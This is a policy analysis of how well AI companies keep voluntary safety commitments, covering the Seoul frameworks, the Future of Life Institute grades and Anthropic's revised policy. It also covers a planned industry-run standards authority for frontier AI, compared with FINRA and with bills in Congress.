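| Step | Protecting children | Publishing a safety framework |
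|---|---|---|
| Measurable promise | The text sets no test | A public document by a fixed date |
| Evidence | Whatever the company publishes about its work | The company's website |
| Independent assessor | University researchers | Several non-profits |
| Published findings | A score and a reason for each company | Online lists of who has published |
| Consequence | None | None |

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, university researchers Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to devise their own test for protecting children. They gave Meta the point because it worked with two child-protection organisations. They also noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, so another assessor could have refused the point.

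Anyone can check online whether a company has kept its promise to publish a framework, but a few pages of generalities would be enough to keep it. Outsiders would struggle to check the more important Seoul promise, to stop work on a model that is too dangerous, because each company sets its own threshold and holds most of the test results.

Most of the available studies deal only with whether companies kept their promises, not with whether a forum caused them to or whether risk fell. A company that kept every promise might have behaved the same way without the forum, and its models might still have become more dangerous as they became more capable.

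### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had asked outsiders to try to make its model misbehave. They applied these to all 16 companies that had signed, the last of which, Apple, did so in July 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the points, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports.

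The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir has a score of zero in the first count and full marks in the second.

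A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it, and just one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, largely because companies that made no models for generating them got the points automatically.

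All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they earned through private testing agreements with the institute. The researchers found no evidence that companies shared such information through the consortium.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. The gap may reflect the Forum's work, but its members are also among the richest developers, and all six were in the first group of seven to sign. The seventh, Inflection AI, did not belong to the Forum and scored 37%, but Inflection is a poor comparison because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024.

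### Who published a framework after Seoul

Twenty companies have now signed the Seoul commitments. By December 2025, 12 of them had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The 12 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

That leaves eight companies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. As of mid-2026,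 Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework.

xAI was late. It published a draft in February 2025 and then missed its own deadline for the final version, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported that May. The version that Future of Life Institute (2025) later listed was dated 20 August, six months after the Paris summit.

Some of the published frameworks omit the hardest part of the promise, which is to halt deployment or development under stated conditions. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all 12 on 65 criteria and found that even when a framework contains a commitment, the wording may be too vague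 for anyone to tell whether the company has kept it.

### Who later weakened one

Four of those six companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index did not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

Anthropic has explained its change in the most detail. Its original policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous ability and promised stronger safeguards at each one, with a pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the most demanding safeguards are now in the second category.

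Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, and outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances.

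Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote already let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, who pointed this out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. But they also wrote that many people had believed the promise was binding, that Anthropic had not corrected them, and that other companies might use its example as an excuse. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and that a third party would check each year whether it had followed its main procedures.

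The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another objection is that the Seoul promise to stop has no exception for a company whose rivals continue. Anthropic could answer that each company sets its own thresholds and may change them. Nobody has the authority to decide who is right, and Anthropic faced no penalty for the change. It has revised the policy at least four more times since, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

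### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The summer 2026 AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

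| Company | Overall grade | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Published |
| OpenAI | C | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ | Published |
| Z.ai | D- | Signed but not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | Published |
| DeepSeek | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | Signed but not published |

xAI published a framework and failed, while Alibaba signed nothing and did slightly better. The grades measure how good the reviewers think a company's safety practices are, and keeping promises is only a small part of that. Anthropic came first even though the reviewers criticised it for dropping one.

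The companies supply much of the evidence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It lists Anthropic's Seoul framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's own survey answer. The previous edition, Future of Life Institute (2025), used the same words for xAI. This time xAI did not return the survey, and its entry changed to "in progress".

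The institute has also long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and several of its reviewers share its concern about them, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because the customers who use those models choose their own safeguards.

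Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. That is plausible, since executives dislike ranking last, but he gave no example of a company changing a practice because of its grade.

### Assessors inside the company

The Global Network Initiative, the forum on privacy and free expression, gives its assessors access that the academics and the Future of Life Institute lack. Every two or three years, each member company hires an assessor from a list the board has approved. The assessor reads internal policies, interviews staff and examines a sample of real cases, such as a government's demand for a user's messages. Board members from human-rights groups, universities and investment firms then discuss the findings with the company members. Together they decide whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" to follow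 the principles and is improving over time, and the public gets a summary.

This system works well for promises about procedure. If a company has promised to challenge unlawful demands, an assessor can pick ten demands and see what its lawyers did. An assessor of an AI company could likewise pick several model releases and compare the internal test results with the company's thresholds.

But the company chooses and pays the assessor, and can withhold trade secrets and legal advice. The law can also block access. In January 2014, seven months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about US surveillance, the organisation reported that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were complying with its principles. The assessors could not examine how the companies handled secret national-security orders, because US law barred the companies from discussing them. An assessor of an AI company could have the same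 difficulty with classified tests.

In the round of assessments it published in 2020, the board found that all 11 companies were making good-faith efforts. Companies that volunteer for such scrutiny may well be unusually conscientious, but the standard is also forgiving because a company can break a particular promise and still be making a good-faith effort.

### The Partnership on AI's progress hub

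On 6 July 2026, during the UN dialogue in Geneva, the Partnership on AI announced the Global AI Progress Hub, an online record of what organisations are doing to make AI responsible. Organisations will describe their own actions, progress and results, and the Partnership will host and manage the site. The public should be able to use it from spring 2027. According to the Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, the Hub will eventually include the results of AI summits and international commitments on governance.

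A second project, an annual report called *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, is meant to assess whether these actions have real-world results. A working group from inside and outside the Partnership's community will guide the method. The Partnership calls the report independent, but the report will draw on what organisations choose to submit, and partners are helping to fund the work (Partnership on AI, 2026). The early contributors the Partnership named were BBC StoryWorks and a series on AI run by the think tank New America, neither of which develops frontier models.

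The hub could still save researchers a lot of searching. Wang and colleagues had to go through hundreds of documents, and recommended that companies publish a report on what they had done about a commitment six months after making it. The hub could ask companies for these reports. It would be more useful if it also listed every promise each company had made, including those the company had submitted nothing about, because companies are unlikely to volunteer their failures.

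The Partnership has assessed companies from the outside before. For a report published in spring 2026, its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 AI developers documented the effects of their models after release, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). If submissions to the annual report are checked against such evidence, companies will have less control over the result.

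### What happened in older industries

Forums of companies and civil society have checked promises about clothing, timber and diamonds for much longer than promises about AI. In July 2020 MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a human-rights clinic at Harvard Law School, published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*. The study covers 40 international multi-stakeholder initiatives that set standards for business, including Fairtrade International, the Forest Stewardship Council and the Global Network Initiative. It draws on about ten years of research into how such initiatives operate, including who governs them, what their standards cover, how they monitor companies and what victims of abuse can do.

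MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives could help with learning and building trust, but did not effectively hold companies to account, protect people's rights or provide a remedy for victims. Only 13% had people from affected groups, such as farm workers, on their governing bodies. MSI Integrity also found that monitoring was too weak to detect many abuses, and it saw little evidence that the initiatives had protected the people they were meant to help. It wanted governments to regulate companies instead of relying on the initiatives.

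Monitoring can fail badly, as it did at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan. In September 2012, a fire there trapped many workers and killed more than 250 people. Auditors had certified the factory only weeks earlier under SA8000, a labour standard whose advisers included companies, unions and non-profits.

Defenders objected that the study judged the initiatives mainly by their design and gave too little weight to research on their effects. A badly designed body can still improve conditions in some places, particularly where the government doesn't enforce its own labour laws. The forty bodies, which work on issues ranging from palm oil to internet censorship, are also too varied for one conclusion to apply to them all. The study provides stronger evidence that such bodies often lack the means to enforce promises than that they achieve nothing.

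Some of this probably applies to AI, because companies also pay for much of the checking and supply most of the evidence. But there are only a few frontier developers, compared with many thousands of clothing factories, so an assessor could examine each one closely. Knowing what to look for is harder. An inspector can see a locked fire exit, but an AI evaluator may not be able to tell whether a model is dangerous, even with full access to it.

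Participants can also disagree over what to promise, before there is anything to check. In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, brought companies and privacy groups together to write a voluntary code on facial recognition. In June 2015 nine privacy and consumer groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, walked out after failing to get the industry to agree even that a company should get people's consent before using the technology to identify strangers on the street by name.

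The walkout drew attention to the dispute, but the talks continued, and a year later the remaining participants published recommendations that did not require consent. Illinois, by contrast, had required consent for collecting biometric data since 2008 and let people sue over violations. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case under that law.

The EU code of practice also went ahead despite a walkout, but the AI Act bound companies whether or not they signed the code. The Seoul commitments were more like the facial-recognition talks, because in most countries companies that refused to sign had no equivalent duty.

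### Did the promises change anything?

The Seoul summit cannot have caused the earliest frameworks, because Anthropic published its policy eight months before the summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published theirs before it began. Anthropic believes that its example encouraged the other two companies, which would make rivalry the cause of theirs.

The timing of later frameworks is better evidence of the summit's influence. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in the ten days before the February 2025 deadline. They might have done so eventually anyway, but the dates are hard to explain without the promise. The summit seems to have had less influence in China, where the three companies that signed had published no more than DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign.

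The effect of voluntary promises will now be harder to isolate, because since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Seoul promise may have contributed to this law by showing that companies could write these frameworks. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so it could apparently weaken its voluntary policy without changing the one the law covers.

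There is much less evidence that risk fell. Anthropic reports that its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025. The filters probably make its models harder to misuse than they would otherwise be. But its models also contain more information about biology than they did in 2023, so the danger could have grown despite the filters.

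Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

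## The plan for an industry-run standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a private body that would turn companies' voluntary safety promises into detailed standards and decide who is qualified to audit them. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Reportedly, it would be an industry body like the Frontier Model Forum, though the companies originally wanted the government involved.

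### From an essay to a private plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Companies would give the new body their models up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. They would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, it would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations. If the tests revealed major risks, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development, according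 to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

Hassabis had already discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and rival companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted the body to start work within months, ideally before the end of the year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted the United States to lead, but he preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. From its first day, the agency he proposed could block a model's release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

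The White House seemed interested for a while. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Officials also drafted an executive order to create a public-private body. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea, according to 李's article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on a Chinese financial news site. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

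OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body. On 24 September The Information reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Most of what is public about the authority comes from unnamed people who spoke to that one outlet, so the details could easily change.

### What the authority would do

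The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also define what companies must do to keep their earlier voluntary promises. A standard for the Seoul promise about outside assessors, for instance, could specify how many weeks assessors get, whether they may test a model without its safeguards, and what they may publish.

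The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does this for the US government, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. 李 reported that the group had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

The planners also had not settled who could join. The authority would write the criteria for which models need evaluation, and the planners expected Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first round. Those developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, and they might then have to follow rules that the three founders had written.

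The people the group had discussed for the top jobs included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; the investor David Friedberg; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive but had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

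Two possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. Both know a great deal about testing models. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he would be helping to set standards for a company he has close ties to.

By early December the companies had apparently not announced a chief executive, a board, a list of members or a launch date.

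### The White House sets its own deadlines

Meanwhile, the government began doing some of the same work. On 29 September the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed the earlier draft order, evidently found this arrangement easier to accept.

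The administration's AI task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who knows the FINRA model well because he ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. It also commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), although the planned authority was supposed to write the rules for such reports.

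In December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that these promises are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

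The companies will therefore probably choose their auditors before the authority can say what an auditor needs to know. Once those auditors have contracts and experience, the authority may find it awkward to set qualifications they don't meet. But it could also learn from their first audits which tests are practical.

### How FINRA makes brokers obey

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who work for them, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

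FINRA's power comes from federal law, which generally requires a firm that trades securities for the public to join. If FINRA suspects a member of breaking a rule, it can demand documents and testimony. It can then bring a case before a hearing panel, which may impose a fine, suspend the firm or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA fined the share-trading company Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more, partly for giving them false or misleading information.

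The SEC also approves FINRA's rules, usually after publishing them for comment. FINRA's board has more governors from outside the industry than from inside it.

| Feature | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Written standards | Yes | Yes, for testing, incident reports and audits |
| Licensing | Licenses brokers | Would set qualifications for auditors, but not license AI developers |
| Industry funding | Members' fees | Likely, since Hassabis expected companies to pay most of the cost |
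| Direct inspection | Yes | Not settled |
| Compulsory membership | Yes, under federal law | No |
| Government supervision | SEC | No |
| Public seats on the board | More than the industry has | Not settled |
| Fines | Yes | Not settled |
| Expulsion | Keeps a firm from dealing with the public | Not settled, and would not stop a company from releasing models |

The authority shares FINRA's paperwork and probably its source of funding, but the features that make brokers obey FINRA are missing or undecided. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. Members could agree by contract to pay fines, and a court might enforce that agreement. But a company that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA loses most of its business.

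Hassabis's original plan dealt with this by eventually making participation a condition of release. Only a government could impose that condition, and American courts would probably require the government to supervise the body as well. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought a private organisation probably could not wield so much power on its own. By dropping federal oversight, the three companies have made the authority quicker to start but harder to turn into a real regulator.

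Private standards can be enforced without a law if somebody controls a service that everyone needs. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded a council in 2006 to set security standards for card data. A shop that ignores these standards can face penalties through its bank or lose the ability to accept cards. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a cloud provider that refused to host uncertified models. Google is both a founder of the planned authority and a large cloud provider, so its rivals would have good reason to fear such a rule.

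Even an AI standards body that copied FINRA exactly would face problems that FINRA does not. A FINRA examiner can establish whether a broker misled a customer, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, and that the models change between tests. They add that a body with early access to every leading company's models would be an attractive target for foreign spies.

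### The case for letting the companies start

Hassabis argued that large-scale testing needs a lot of money, probably mostly from industry, to hire first-rate technical staff and pay for computing power. AI companies can also act without waiting for Congress. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted the industry to coordinate so that it had enough time to develop AI safely, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026).

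The plan has a respectable precedent in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators founded in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute sends experienced engineers to inspect plants and gives each plant a confidential rating, which can affect its owner's insurance premiums. Executives take the ratings seriously, partly because a major accident at one company's plant would hurt the other companies too.

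But the institute works alongside a government regulator that can close a plant. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then helped force out the owner's top executives. Its expertise and peer pressure were useful, but they worked much better once the government had acted.

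OpenAI itself has made a strong argument for involving the government. The company wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that federal agencies have capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in weapons of mass destruction. A private authority could hire biologists and hackers, but it could not give itself access to an intelligence report on what a terrorist group was trying to build.

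### Is it a cartel?

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Cohere competes with all three founders, so it would benefit from rules that are weaker or cheaper to follow. Still, a safety standard can hurt small companies even if its authors mean well. If every new model needed a $5 million audit, Google could easily pay for it, but a start-up might have to cancel the model. The founders could reduce this problem by applying the standard only to models with dangerous abilities and charging fees in proportion to revenue.

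Companies have used standards bodies to harm their competitors. In the 1970s a company called Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off the fuel to a boiler when its water ran low. An executive at the leading manufacturer was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He helped arrange an official letter that cast doubt on the safety of devices like Hydrolevel's, and his company's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law, although it was a non-profit and had not set out to help the manufacturer.

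The AI authority could get into similar trouble if employees of its founders interpreted the standards. Close supervision by the SEC gives FINRA some protection from antitrust suits, but the authority would have no such supervisor. A slowdown coordinated by competitors would carry even more antitrust risk. Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman who urged suspicion of AI companies seeking antitrust exemptions, is a vice-chair of the White House task force, so the founders cannot count on a sympathetic hearing.

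Some people in the industry share Gomez's worry that open-model developers would struggle to join the discussions. 李 reported that someone who had taken part in the Frontier Model Forum's work had a different doubt. That person thought companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public concern without solving the problem.

### Civil society asks for a law

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former senior executive at Meta, also criticised the industry's attempts to police itself. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted binding international safety rules because he did not trust technology leaders to keep their promises.

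In an open letter to the Senate on 16 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed the plan, non-profit groups asked that any federal framework "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. They also called for compulsory independent audits and asked Congress to let states pass stricter laws. The letter was published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), and its signatories included Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute.

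The letter does not mention the authority, and the timing may be a coincidence. But the letter's demands are hard to reconcile with a body in which AI companies set the rules. The groups also did not ask for seats on such a body, and seats on the Partnership on AI's board had not satisfied Access Now.

Nguyen and colleagues would rather improve the FINRA model than abandon it. They have worked on AI at the National Security Agency and NIST, among other places, and they want to split the work three ways:

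- Only money from outside the industry would pay for writing the safety standards.
- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools.
- Public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations, perhaps with RAND handling national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology handling civil rights.

Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to commit money and model access for several years at a time, so that no company could quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Their main worry about industry funding comes from the 2008 financial crisis, when the public lost trust in credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated. By their reasoning, the three AI companies have started in the wrong place, because writing standards is the job they most want to keep away from industry money.

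### Three bills in Congress

By early December members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verification organisations. The standards authority might, for example, help decide which of these organisations are competent, though the regulator would need to watch for conflicts of interest.

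The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes further. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even the companies' own staff could use them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how quickly a model's capabilities grow, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

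Suppose testers find, ten days before a planned release, that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The private authority could warn the company, but it has no known power to stop the release. Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not release the model without approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would probably have found the problem earlier, and the commerce secretary could block the release. The government could also step in under the FRONTIER Act, but the model would not have failed any binding federal standard.

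The authority's main advantage over these bills is that it could start sooner. If Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, emergency orders would be possible almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which may help, but President Trump, who dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in September, could veto any of the three bills.

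Anthropic has been lobbying for its own bill, a draft of which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act and said it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Such a bill is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call in July for an agency that could block releases from its first day.

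### Who would give civil society a vote?

| Design | Civil society's part |
|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported | Nothing guaranteed |
| White House accord with six companies | No known role |
| A close copy of FINRA | Consultation on rules, and votes for public board members who need not come from civil society |
| Proposal by Nguyen and colleagues | Reserved seats, presumably with votes |
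| The three bills | Probably consultation |

A public governor at FINRA is someone without close ties to the securities industry, such as a professor or a retired official. An AI standards authority with the same kind of board could therefore have a public majority but no representatives from consumer groups or unions. The companies could give civil society more say by reserving seats for groups that choose their own representatives, as the Global Network Initiative does.

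The entry for the bills is based on general American law, which usually requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules and consider public comments before finalizing the rules. Campaigners can sue an agency that skips this step, but they would have no similar right against a private authority. An emergency order to halt a model would probably come too quickly for anyone to comment.
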